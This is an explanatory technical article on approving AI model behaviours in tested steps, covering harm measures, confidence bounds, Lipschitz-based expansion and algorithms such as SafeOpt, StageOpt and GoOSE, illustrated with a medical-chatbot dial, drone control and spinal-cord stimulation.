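# Expanding the set of approved AI model behaviours in tested steps

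## What is being approved, and how is its harm estimated?

Staged approval loosens the limits on an AI model in small, tested steps. A developer starts from a behaviour that already counts as safe enough and wants to permit more, such as letting a chatbot answer a wider range of medical questions or using it after another round of training. The developer runs tests inside the range already approved, works out how harmful nearby untested behaviours could be at worst, and approves those whose worst case stays under a fixed limit. The next round of tests starts from the wider range. Unlike ordinary product testing, staged approval never allows a version whose harm exceeds the limit to run, even as an experiment.

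The idea came from medicine and robotics. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a physician with many possible therapies, some of them new. The physician can't try them freely, because a few might cause severe discomfort or injury. But similar therapies tend to have similar effects, so the physician can start with therapies close to those known to be safe and gradually try less similar ones. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, chose stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. Robotics has the same problem, because a bad controller setting can break the robot. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the approach to language models.

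### The rule, and where it starts

Ordinary constrained optimisation also looks for the most useful model whose harm stays within a limit, but only the final model has to comply, so the search may pass through models that exceed the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version that an algorithm runs to collect data to satisfy the constraints. This includes the slightly altered copies that some training methods try out only to learn which direction of change is an improvement. In the paper's experiments, a conventional method repeatedly violated the constraints but ended closer to the best achievable helpfulness than the method that never violated them.

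Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the looser standard rigorous. They train a candidate model on one part of the data and test it on another. If the test cannot show with high confidence that expected harm is within the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may fall back on the earlier model. This protects the eventual users, but the test runs the candidate before anyone has approved it, so an unsafe candidate breaks the strict rule during the test.

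Whether a final test is enough depends on where the harm falls. If a classifier scores a nasty paragraph inside a sealed test environment and no person ever reads it, the paragraph has probably hurt no one, and a final test seems enough. In medicine, testing a treatment means giving it to patients, so the test itself can harm them. Language models move closer to the medical case when human raters read the outputs, when the model acts on real systems, or when it learns from live users. Chen and colleagues point out that people may inspect or even deploy the policies produced during training. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that an agent may have to go offline if it violates its safety constraints, and then it learns nothing more.

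Under the strict rule, a developer needs a *starting set* of behaviours accepted as safe before the first test. Sui and colleagues call it a "seed" set. Chen and colleagues assume slightly more: a known starting model whose harm is below the limit by some positive amount, its *safety margin*. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) derive the same requirement in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They ask for an update procedure that is safe whatever new training data it receives. Because the dataset could be empty, which may leave the model unchanged, such a procedure can exist only if the original model already meets the limit.

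All of these methods need a starting set from elsewhere, typically from a past deployment or a separate evaluation, and a mistake in that set carries through to everything approved later.

### Three things a developer can approve

The simplest thing to approve is a new value for a single number that changes how a fixed model acts, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

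Another dial is steering strength. The developer adds a fixed direction, multiplied by a number α, to the model's internal activations, which pushes its replies towards or away from some trait. Harm may not rise or fall steadily as α grows. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of most individual tokens (words or word fragments) rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, and its experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions. An unsafe setting might therefore lie between two safe ones, so testing both ends of the dial is not enough to approve the settings between them.

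A *policy* is a model's rule for choosing outputs, which assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each input. Every dial setting fixes a policy, but policies can differ in far more ways than one dial allows. Because a policy is a set of probabilities, an approved policy may still produce harmful outputs, but approval means that they are rare or mild enough.

The third candidate is the vector of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to certify a whole region of weights, so that later training may end anywhere inside it. In their experiments, they measured harm as the error rate on a task the model had learned earlier. This fits the mathematics of a harm limit, but it is quite different from harm in the everyday sense.

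Whichever of the three is being approved, the *approved set* contains those currently certified to stay within the limit. It begins as the starting set and grows from there. Much of what lies outside it may be harmless, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Harm as a number

To compare behaviours with a limit, the developer needs a *harm measure*, a rule that assigns a number to each behaviour. The usual choice is an average. Draw an input x from some population of inputs, let the policy π produce an output y, and give the pair a score ℓ(x, y). Then

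H(π) = average of ℓ(x, y) over inputs x and over the outputs y that π produces.

The *harm limit* h is the highest acceptable value, and the requirement is H(π) ≤ h. In the medical question-answering case that Prinster and colleagues study, the score reflects false claims in the answer. The user sets h, and no theorem says what it should be. (Many papers, that of Sui and colleagues among them, use the opposite sign: a safety value f must stay at or above a threshold. Putting a minus sign in front of both the value and the threshold converts one form into the other.)

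An average of this sort is meaningful only for a stated population of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines its probabilities for a model together with a stated distribution of prompts, and warns against reading them as rates in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations reveal little about how often misbehaviour will occur after release, partly because the test inputs are unrepresentative and models can generally recognise them as tests. It simulates deployment conversations instead, and its estimates were informative about the rates after release. A certificate for staged approval has the same weakness as other evaluations, because H will be wrong for actual use if users ask different things from the testers,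 however precisely the testers measured it.

A limit on average harm can also allow severe harm in some cases. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and the limit on the average is 0.05. A model that scores 0.95 on one case in twenty and 0 on the rest averages 0.0475 and passes. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves more generally that, for any severity threshold τ above the permitted average μ, a fraction α of cases can exceed τ while the average stays within μ, provided ατ < μ. If harm is never negative, the limit does keep the share of cases above τ to at most μ/τ, but that can still be many cases.

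They propose limiting the share of cases whose harm exceeds τ, rather than the mean harm. If each case scores 1 when its harm exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, the average score is the share of bad cases, so the framework's mathematics stays the same. But the score doesn't record how severe the harm is, so an output just over the threshold and a catastrophic one both count as 1. Eshra and colleagues distinguish such outputs by giving each response a severity and then estimating the probability that severity reaches a given level. A developer who cares about both the frequency and the severity of harm could set several thresholds, each with its own limit.

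The average risk over many inputs can also be low while the risk on one of them is high, and a single reply to an input reveals little about the risk on that input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had drawn at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request can have a tiny probability of drawing a harmful reply and still draw one in 10,000 tries.

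Even a low harm rate can produce harmful outputs regularly if a model handles enough requests. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million requests a day, a harm rate of one in a million gives about one harmful output daily. A limit of h = 0.01 would allow 10,000 a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

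### From test results to a confidence bound

The developer cannot observe H directly, so they estimate it from a sample. They draw n inputs independently from the chosen population, run the policy once on each, and have a judge score every output 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The judge might be a classifier, a list of banned words or a human moderator. The resulting guarantee applies to harm as that judge scores it, so it does not cover forms of harm the judge misses.

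The harmful fraction in the sample, Ĥ, will differ from the true rate by luck. A *confidence bound* adds enough to cover the bad luck: it is a value computed from the data that the true harm exceeds only with a small stated probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of bounded independent quantities, supplies one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≤ Ĥ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

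The developer approves the policy if the whole right-hand side is at or below h. An error term of 0.01 with δ = 0.001 requires roughly 34,500 tests, which is ln(1000), or about 6.908, divided by 2 × 0.01². If 600 of those tests were harmful, Ĥ would be about 1.7% and the bound about 2.7%. The developer would then approve the policy under a limit of 3% but not 2%, even though its measured rate is under 2%.

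| Error term | Tests needed at δ = 0.001 | Tests needed at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,400 | about 2,800 |
| 0.01 | about 34,500 | about 69,100 |
| 0.001 | about 3.5 million | about 6.9 million |

The number of tests needed depends much more on the precision of the bound than on the confidence in it. Making a wrong bound a thousand times less likely only doubles the number of tests, whereas cutting the error term by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many.

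Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a finite variance. For 0-or-1 harm, however, it could take 2.5 million tests to match the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives with 34,500. Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test in their main method, which is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. They offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

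The exact Clopper-Pearson binomial bound, which Nazeri and colleagues use, is much better for rare harm. If n tests produce no harmful output, its one-sided form puts the true rate at no more than 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 0.001, 688 clean tests are enough to certify a rate below 1%, but certifying a rate below one in a million would take about 6.9 million. Plain sampling therefore can't certify very low limits on most budgets.

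The bound depends on conditions that are easy to break. The test cases must be independent draws from the stated population, which, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note, rules out hand-picking them by some heuristic. The worst prompts a red team can find are useful for discovering failures, but they don't give a bound on average harm across ordinary users. Hoeffding's inequality also requires harm to have a known range. For scores between a and b, the error term is multiplied by b − a. If harm has no upper limit, as with financial loss, extreme values can make the bound fail.

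### Distance, and how fast harm can change

Testing a behaviour bounds the harm of that behaviour only. To bound the harm of an untested behaviour, the developer needs some assurance that similar behaviours have similar harm. This requires a measure of similarity and a limit on how much harm can change for a given change in behaviour.

The measure is a distance d(a, b) between two behaviours. It is zero only when they are the same, it is equal in both directions, and going through a third behaviour never makes it shorter. For a dial, the distance can be the difference between two settings. For weights, it can be the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. For policies, a common choice is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of outputs.

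The speed limit is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that harm can change per unit of distance. In the form that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use, restated for harm, the condition for every pair of behaviours is

|H(a) − H(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b).

A shower tap works the same way. Suppose the water is at 38°C, it becomes too hot at 45°C, and each degree of turn changes the temperature by at most 0.5°C. The tap can then be turned by up to 14 degrees without trying the positions in between, because 14 × 0.5 = 7. The water may well stay cooler than 45°C, since L describes the worst case. But if each degree of turn can actually change the temperature by 2°C, the same 14-degree turn could scald someone.

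One could roughly measure L for a shower by turning the tap, but for a model L has to come from an assumption or from the model's structure. Chen and colleagues derive L = M/(1 − γ)^(3/2) for policy parameters, where M caps how fast the log-probability of any output can change as the parameters move, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. At γ = 0.9, L is about 32 times M, and at γ = 0.99 it is 1,000 times M. A constant that large is still valid, but it allows only very short steps from anything already tested.

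## How can testing one behaviour show that an untested one is safe?

The strict rule requires approval before a behaviour's first run, so the evidence for a new behaviour must come from tests of similar behaviours. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) instead suggests taking an AI solution that already counts as acceptable, using it for a certain period, and promoting it to a "strongly acceptable" set if it behaves well.

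### The expansion step

Suppose the developer has tested a behaviour x and has an upper confidence bound u(x) on its harm. Let x' be an untested behaviour at distance d(x, x'). Harm can rise by at most L · d(x, x') between the two, so the developer can approve every x' for which

u(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ h.

In other words, a test at x approves everything within a distance of (h − u(x)) / L.

For example, a dial x, from 0 to 1, could set how much detail a model gives on medical questions. At 0 the model says little more than "see a doctor", and at 1 it discusses doses and drug interactions at length. Harm is the share of answers containing a dangerous error. The limit is h = 0.10, and L = 0.20, so turning the dial from 0 to 1 adds at most 20 percentage points of harm. The starting set contains only x = 0.

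| Setting tested | Bound u(x) | Room left under the limit | Step (room ÷ 0.20) | Approved up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.575 |

After the first round, the developer has approved every setting up to 0.30 but has run the model only at 0. The developer next tests at 0.30, the edge of the approved set, because a test further in would extend the set less. For instance, a bound of 0.045 at x = 0.10 would approve settings only up to 0.375.

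The steps shrink because each one is proportional to the room left under the limit, which decreases as harm rises. They also turn out to be shorter than necessary. Between 0 and 0.30, the bound rose by 0.02, a third of what L allows. But the developer can't assume the same gentler slope for the next step, because harm might rise faster further along the dial.

Measurement error stops the expansion early. Suppose each bound lies 0.01 above the true harm, which takes roughly 34,500 tests per setting with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.001. The true harm at the three settings is then 0.03, 0.05 and 0.075. If it keeps rising at the rate seen between the last two, it reaches 0.10 at x = 0.70. But the bound reaches 0.10 at x = 0.62, which leaves no room for another step. Each further round covers five-eighths of the remaining distance to 0.62, so the approved set extends to about 0.603, then 0.614,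 but never passes 0.62. The settings between 0.62 and 0.70 are safe, but the developer can't show it with tests of this precision. Cutting the error to 0.001 would move the stopping point to about 0.69, but would take 3.5 million tests per setting.

### Why the approved set stays safe

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove by induction that this procedure never approves a behaviour over the limit. S₀ is the starting set, and Sₙ is the approved set after n rounds. The claim is that every behaviour in every Sₙ has harm of at most h.

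For S₀ this is an assumption. Now suppose it holds for Sₙ₋₁, and take any x' in Sₙ. The rule admitted x' because some x in Sₙ₋₁ satisfies u(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ h. Therefore

H(x') ≤ H(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ u(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because u(x) is a valid bound, and the third is the approval rule. So the claim holds for Sₙ and, by repeating the argument, for every later round.

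The inequalities need only a valid bound at x. Getting that bound required running x, and the induction shows that this run also stayed within the limit, because x was already in the approved set. Errors also don't accumulate across steps as they would in a long extrapolation. The bound at 0.50 comes from a new test at 0.50, so it doesn't depend on how loose the bound at 0 was.

The proof depends on four premises, one of which is that the starting set is safe. If the true harm at x = 0 were 0.12, the first test would break the rule.

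The confidence bounds must also hold for all settings and rounds at once, not just for one setting fixed in advance. Suppose the dial has 1,000 settings, each with a bound that fails independently with probability 0.001. The chance that at least one fails is then about 63%, and one bound that is too low can be enough to admit an unsafe setting. A simple fix is to split the permitted failure probability δ into shares, one for each setting and round, that add up to no more than δ. Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023), in *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design*, do this for a finite grid of settings and an unlimited number of rounds. The number of tests needed rises only slowly as the shares shrink.

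The third premise is that L is at least as large as the steepest real change in harm. If L is too small, the first inequality in the proof fails. A later section covers the consequences.

Finally, the relation between dial and harm must not change over time. Otherwise, a test at 0.30 in January can't support approval of 0.50 in June. This condition is doubtful for a public chatbot, since users may start asking different questions or someone may publish a new way round the model's safeguards. If the change follows something measurable, such as a robot's battery level, Berkenkamp and colleagues add that quantity to the model as an input. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) instead models harm as a function of setting and time. Its algorithm tracked a moving safe region without a separate step for detecting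 changes, and compared favourably with SafeOpt on safety in synthetic tests. But the developer must then make an assumption about how quickly harm can drift, which may be no easier to know than L.

### SafeOpt, step by step

The expansion step doesn't say which approved behaviour to test next. It is also wasteful if the developer treats every test separately, because 34,500 outputs at 0.30 then do nothing to sharpen the estimate at 0.35. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, deals with both problems. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for harm at every setting, tested or not. Lau and colleagues restate the algorithm for a quantity that must stay below a limit. In each round it goes through these steps:

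1. **Estimate.** Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far. This gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting.
2. **Interval.** Form the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β is a multiplier large enough to make the intervals valid everywhere at once. Keep only the part that overlaps with the intervals from earlier rounds, and call its ends ℓ(x) and u(x).
3. **Approved set.** Approve every x' for which u(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ h for some x that was already approved.
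4. **Possible expanders.** List each approved x for which ℓ(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ h for at least one x' still outside the set. A good result at such an x could enlarge the set.
5. **Possible optima.** List each approved x whose lower end ℓ(x) is no higher than the smallest u in the approved set. Any of these might be the best setting.
6. **Choice.** Test whichever setting on the two lists has the widest interval, then start again.

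Step 2 keeps only the overlap of the intervals, so u(x) can fall but never rise, and the approved set therefore never shrinks. Keeping only the overlap is valid because, if the true harm lies in every interval, it also lies in their overlap.

Approval uses the pessimistic end of the interval because an overly optimistic estimate there could lead the developer to run a harmful model. The search for expanders uses the optimistic end, since an error there only wastes a test. On the medical dial, suppose that after three rounds the interval at x = 0.10 runs from 0.03 to 0.05. Even if the true harm there is 0.03, a test could approve settings only up to 0.45, which the developer has already approved. At x = 0.55, where the interval runs from 0.065 to 0.095, a test could at best approve settings up to 0.725, so this setting is a possible expander. So is x = 0.50, if its interval runs from 0.07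 to 0.085. SafeOpt would test 0.55 rather than 0.50 because its interval is twice as wide.

Sui and colleagues tried testing the most promising approved setting each time, a method they called Safe-UCB. On 100 random functions it did worse on average than SafeOpt, because it sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the approved set that would have led to better ones, and so got stuck at a local optimum.

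They also ran the algorithms on a set of real film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. A standard algorithm with no safety rule fell below the threshold on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Across the data, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, though very rarely. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows a small probability of failure and rests on assumptions that real ratings may not satisfy.

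SafeOpt mixes expansion with the search for the best setting, and later versions separate the two into stages, which the next section compares.

### What the Gaussian process assumes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown harm at each setting as normally distributed and the harms at different settings as correlated. The *kernel*, a function k(x, x'), sets how strongly the harms at settings x and x' are correlated. A common choice is k = exp(−s²/(2l²)), where s is the distance between the two settings and l is a length scale that the developer chooses. Under this model, settings much closer together than l have nearly the same harm, and the harms at settings several length scales apart are almost uncorrelated.

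With a single test at setting a and a result y, the formulas are short:

μ(x) = k(x, a) · y / (1 + λ)

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, a)² / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and the standard deviation before any test is 1. If l = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, the test cuts the standard deviation at a to 0.45. At a distance of 0.2 from a, the standard deviation only falls to 0.84, and at 0.6 it is almost unchanged. With more tests, the products become matrix products, but the logic is the same. The result y appears in the estimate but not in σ, so the model's uncertainty depends on where the developer has tested and not on what the tests found.

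A badly chosen kernel can give narrow intervals that miss the true function. Re-estimating the kernel's length scales from data that the algorithm selected can also produce intervals that miss it. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length scales before their experiments began.

Harm is a fixed but unknown function, not a random one. In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) therefore treat the Gaussian process as "only an aid to algorithm design" and base their guarantee on two other assumptions.

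The first limits the complexity of the harm function. The kernel looks like a smooth bump centred on some setting. Adding bumps of different heights, some upside down, produces many different functions. The functions that such sums can equal or approach, and whose complexity is finite, form the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. The *RKHS norm* measures this complexity. A single bump of height 0.1 has a norm of 0.1. Building a function that changes sharply over a distance much shorter than l takes tall bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so such a function has a large norm. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that the developer knows an upper bound B on the norm of the harm function.

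A bound on the norm also implies a Lipschitz constant. For the kernel above, this constant is at most B/l, so B = 1 and l = 0.2 give L = 5. This is 25 times the value in the medical example, so every step would be 25 times shorter. A developer with independent reason to believe L is smaller can use that value to take proportionally longer steps.

The other assumption is that the noise, the difference between a test result and the true harm, is *sub-Gaussian*. This means that its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. Formally, for a fixed number R and every real number t, the average of exp(t · noise), given everything observed earlier, is at most exp(t²R²/2). R acts like a standard deviation. Noise with a bounded range always meets this condition. For a test of one output scored 0 or 1, R = 0.5 is large enough, and averaging 100 independent outputs per test reduces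 R to 0.05.

### The multiplier β

Under these assumptions Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm lies within βσ(x) of μ(x) at every setting and in every round, where

β = B + R · √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

B covers an error that would exist even with perfect measurements. The model's estimate starts at zero and returns towards zero away from the data, and a more complex function can differ more from that estimate. The rest of the formula covers noise, so R multiplies all of it. The term ln(1/δ) grows as the required confidence rises, and the 1 is a constant from the proof.

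The remaining term, γ, is the *maximum information gain*, the most that as many tests as have been run so far could have revealed about the harm function if the developer had chosen the most informative points. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) measures it as the mutual information between the function and the noisy results. For tests at a given set of points, that is half the logarithm of the determinant of I + K/λ, where K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of tested points and I is the identity matrix. Including γ allows the bound to hold everywhere at once. A more flexible kernel allows more functions, so noise can distort the estimate in more ways, and γ is larger.

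Early tests reveal a lot, but later ones mostly repeat what nearby tests have shown, so γ usually grows slowly. For the kernel above, it grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1), where T is the number of tests and d the number of dials. This bound rises slowly with one dial but much faster with dozens, where it gives much less assurance that γ will stay small.

To see which terms matter, take B = 1, single outputs scored 0 or 1 (R = 0.5), γ = 7 and δ = 0.001, and change one number at a time:

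| Case | β |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.7 |
| B doubled to 2 | 4.7 |
| γ doubled to 14 | 4.3 |
| δ cut to 0.000001 | 4.3 |
| 100 outputs per test (R = 0.05) | 1.3 |

Here too, requiring more confidence changes the result only slightly. The value of B matters more, and it is the only number in the formula that the developer can neither choose nor easily measure.

Sui and colleagues used an older formula, in which the multiplier is the square root of an expression containing 300γ · ln³(t/δ), where t is the round. With the starting values above and t = 100, that gives a multiplier of about 1,790, compared with 3.7 from the newer formula. Harm only runs from 0 to 1, so a developer using intervals that wide could approve nothing in practice. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even the newer formula can be too cautious, partly because γ describes the most informative tests possible rather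 than the ones the developer ran. They recommend a version, based on Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, that uses the determinant for the points actually tested and that a computer can evaluate directly. Many implementations have set β to 2 or 3, which gives up the guarantee; a later section covers the consequences.

### Approving from the model alone

The intervals also hold at untested settings, so the developer could do without L and approve any x' whose own upper bound u(x') is at or below h. Sui and colleagues mention this option. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adopted it when they first used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-rotor drone, because L was one more number to tune. According to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning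 and Robot Learning*, early work by Berkenkamp's group introduced this kind of safe search to control and robotics.

The safety proof still holds after this change and becomes almost trivial, because if every upper bound is valid, every setting whose bound is under the limit is safe. It is harder to prove that the approved set will grow as far as it could. The larger drawback is that safety now depends entirely on B, R and the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues argue that an algorithm should use a Lipschitz constant where one is known, and this seems right for a developer who can defend a value of L more easily than a value of B. A domain expert can at least argue about whether "harm rises by at most two points per tenth of a turn", while few people have any intuition about an RKHS norm.

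When L is unknown, Lau and colleagues keep the expansion step but replace L with an upper bound on the slope between adjacent settings, which they compute from the Gaussian process.

### Several limits at once

The original SafeOpt uses one function as both the goal and the safety measure. This works for spinal stimulation, where a stronger muscle response is better and a very weak one counts as unsafe. It doesn't work for the medical dial, because an algorithm that minimises harm would probably choose 0, the setting where the model tells everyone to see a doctor.

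SafeOpt-MC, the extension in the 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, separates usefulness from harm and allows several harm measures, each with its own limit. A setting enters the approved set only if it passes the expansion test for every measure, though the evidence for each measure can come from a different neighbour. If the dial can go up to 0.575 on dangerous errors but only 0.40 on privacy breaches, the approved set ends at 0.40. Usefulness determines which settings are possible optima, and the harm measures determine which are possible expanders. The algorithm tests the candidate with the widest interval on usefulness or any harm measure. The starting set has to meet every limit. The induction proof still works when the same inequalities are applied to each measure in turn. However, β becomes somewhat larger because each round now produces several results and γ has to cover them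 all.

The drone experiments showed why limiting one measure may not be enough. The researchers wanted the drone to follow a sudden one-metre change in its target position as closely as possible. They first ran the algorithm with a limit on tracking error alone. It expanded towards settings that scored very well on that measure by making the drone react faster and more aggressively. Such settings also amplify noise in the sensor readings, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With both limits, the algorithm found better settings than the original and stopped expanding before it violated either limit.

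A chatbot developer who limits only the rate of false medical claims could have the same problem. Accurate instructions for a lethal overdose would not raise that rate, even though they are harmful.

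## How far can the approved set grow, and at what cost?

On the medical dial, measurement error stopped the expansion before it had covered every safe setting. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give a general definition of where expansion ends. Take a set S of safe behaviours and suppose the developer can measure harm anywhere in it to within an error ε. With signs converted for harm, one round of expansion gives

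R_ε(S) = S, plus every x for which H(x') + ε + L · d(x', x) ≤ h for some x' in S.

The developer then repeats the operation on each new result. The *reachable set* is the limit of this process from the starting set S₀, so it contains everything the developer could ever approve from S₀ with that L and ε. On the dial, it contains the settings below 0.62 when ε = 0.01, and below 0.70 when measurement is perfect.

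The reachable set is defined using the true harm, so nobody can work it out in advance, but it serves as a standard for judging algorithms. Doubling L on a continuous dial halves every step but doesn't change the end point. If the dial has fixed notches, a larger L can stop the expansion altogether, because a step too short to reach the next notch adds nothing to the approved set.

### Safe regions that expansion never finds

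The approved set cannot reach a second group of acceptable behaviours if every path to it passes through behaviours that exceed the harm limit. That second group may be larger than the first and contain more useful behaviours. A test lets the developer move a certain distance in any direction, but only because harm cannot exceed the limit within that distance. No permitted step can therefore cross the gap between the groups, however narrow it is.

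The medical dial could have such a ridge. Suppose that at 0.75 the model gives doses but leaves out drug interactions, so harm is above 0.10. At 0.90 it includes the interactions, and harm falls to 0.05. The setting 0.90 is safe and probably more useful than anything below 0.70, but expansion from 0 never approves it. With ε = 0.01, a stretch of settings with a true harm of 0.095 would also stop the expansion, even though that is within the 0.10 limit.

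For this reason, the algorithms guarantee only the best *reachable* behaviour, which may be worse than the best safe one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) accepts the same restriction for control policies, since finding a disconnected safe policy would mean running policies that might be unsafe. Choosing tests more cleverly would not help if the developer knows only L, because tests in the first valley would give the same results whether or not the second valley was safe.

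A better starting set can help the approved set grow further. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set combined with cautious settings can leave an algorithm stuck near its starting point. If an earlier version of the chatbot had run safely at 0.90, the developer could include that setting in the starting set and expand from both sides of the band.

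### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt mixes expansion with optimisation, while StageOpt, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, expands the approved set first and then optimises. In the first stage, it repeatedly tests the possible expander with the widest interval, until all those intervals are narrower than ε. In the second, it searches the approved set for the most useful setting, for example by repeatedly testing the one with the highest optimistic estimate of usefulness.

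When SafeOpt looks for the widest interval, it may have to compare uncertainty about harm with uncertainty about usefulness, which can be on quite different scales. StageOpt avoids this comparison by working in separate stages. Its first stage can also measure harm alone, which might save money if usefulness is expensive to judge.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the first stage is safe and the approved set covers the reachable set after at most t* tests. Here t* is the smallest number that satisfies

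t* / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²,

where N is the number of behaviours reachable with perfect measurement, C depends only on the noise, and β and γ are the confidence multiplier and the information gain from the previous section. The proof counts rounds of growth. As long as the approved set stays the same, each test narrows the widest remaining interval, and about Cβ²γ/ε² tests bring all of them below ε. At that point, either the set grows by at least one behaviour or there is nothing left to add. Since it can grow at most N times, multiplying the two numbers gives the bound.

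The theorem proves that the expansion finishes, but its bound is too loose to be a good guide to how many tests to plan for. If the dial moves in steps of 0.01, there are N = 70 settings. With B = 1, γ = 7, δ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and 100 outputs per test, the formula gives about 11 million tests, or 1.1 billion outputs, and more as γ grows. Testing all 70 settings separately, until Hoeffding's inequality gave each an interval of the same width, would take about 17 million outputs in total.

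A second theorem guarantees that the search for usefulness finds a setting within a tolerance ζ of the best one in the expanded set. Halving ζ takes at least four times as many tests.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt in simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of settings. For each type of problem, they drew 30 random combinations of functions and ran 100 tests from each of 10 safe starting points. StageOpt expanded the approved set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, although the two did about equally well in the simplest case.

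They also used StageOpt to choose spinal-cord stimulation for one tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain grip. The experiment ran for 564 trials over 10 weeks. In each trial, a 32-channel electrode array delivered one stimulation pattern, and the researchers adjusted its frequency and amplitude within a narrow range. The algorithm learned how useful the patterns were from preferences between them instead of numerical scores. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, its patterns clearly beat the physicians' best choice. It never tested an unsafe pattern during the experiment.

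This is encouraging evidence that the method can work on a person, but it comes from a single patient, and the claim about the whole safe region depends on the physicians' judgement. The analysis also assumes that the patient's condition and response to stimulation did not improve during the experiment. They may well have improved over 10 weeks of rehabilitation, in which case some of the gain would not be due to the algorithm.

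### Testing only what a wanted behaviour needs

StageOpt maps the whole reachable set even if the developer cares about only a small part of it. Suppose a chatbot has a second dial for the detail of its legal answers, and the developer wants only to raise the medical dial to 0.5. StageOpt would then waste most of its tests finding out how far the legal dial could go.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method that starts from the behaviour someone wants. An ordinary optimiser with no safety rule proposes a setting. If the setting is already in the approved set, GoOSE runs it. Otherwise, GoOSE finds approved settings where a good result could lead to approval of the proposal, or of a setting on the way to it, and tests the most uncertain of these. It repeats this until it can approve the proposal or rule it out. If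 it rules the proposal out, the optimiser proposes another.

GoOSE keeps an optimistic set alongside the approved one and rejects any proposal outside it. The optimistic set contains every setting that expansion could still reach if harm at the approved settings were as low as the data allow, with ε added for measurement error. A rejected proposal might still be safe. On the medical dial with ε = 0.01, GoOSE would eventually reject 0.65, whose true harm is about 0.094, because tests of that precision can't certify it.

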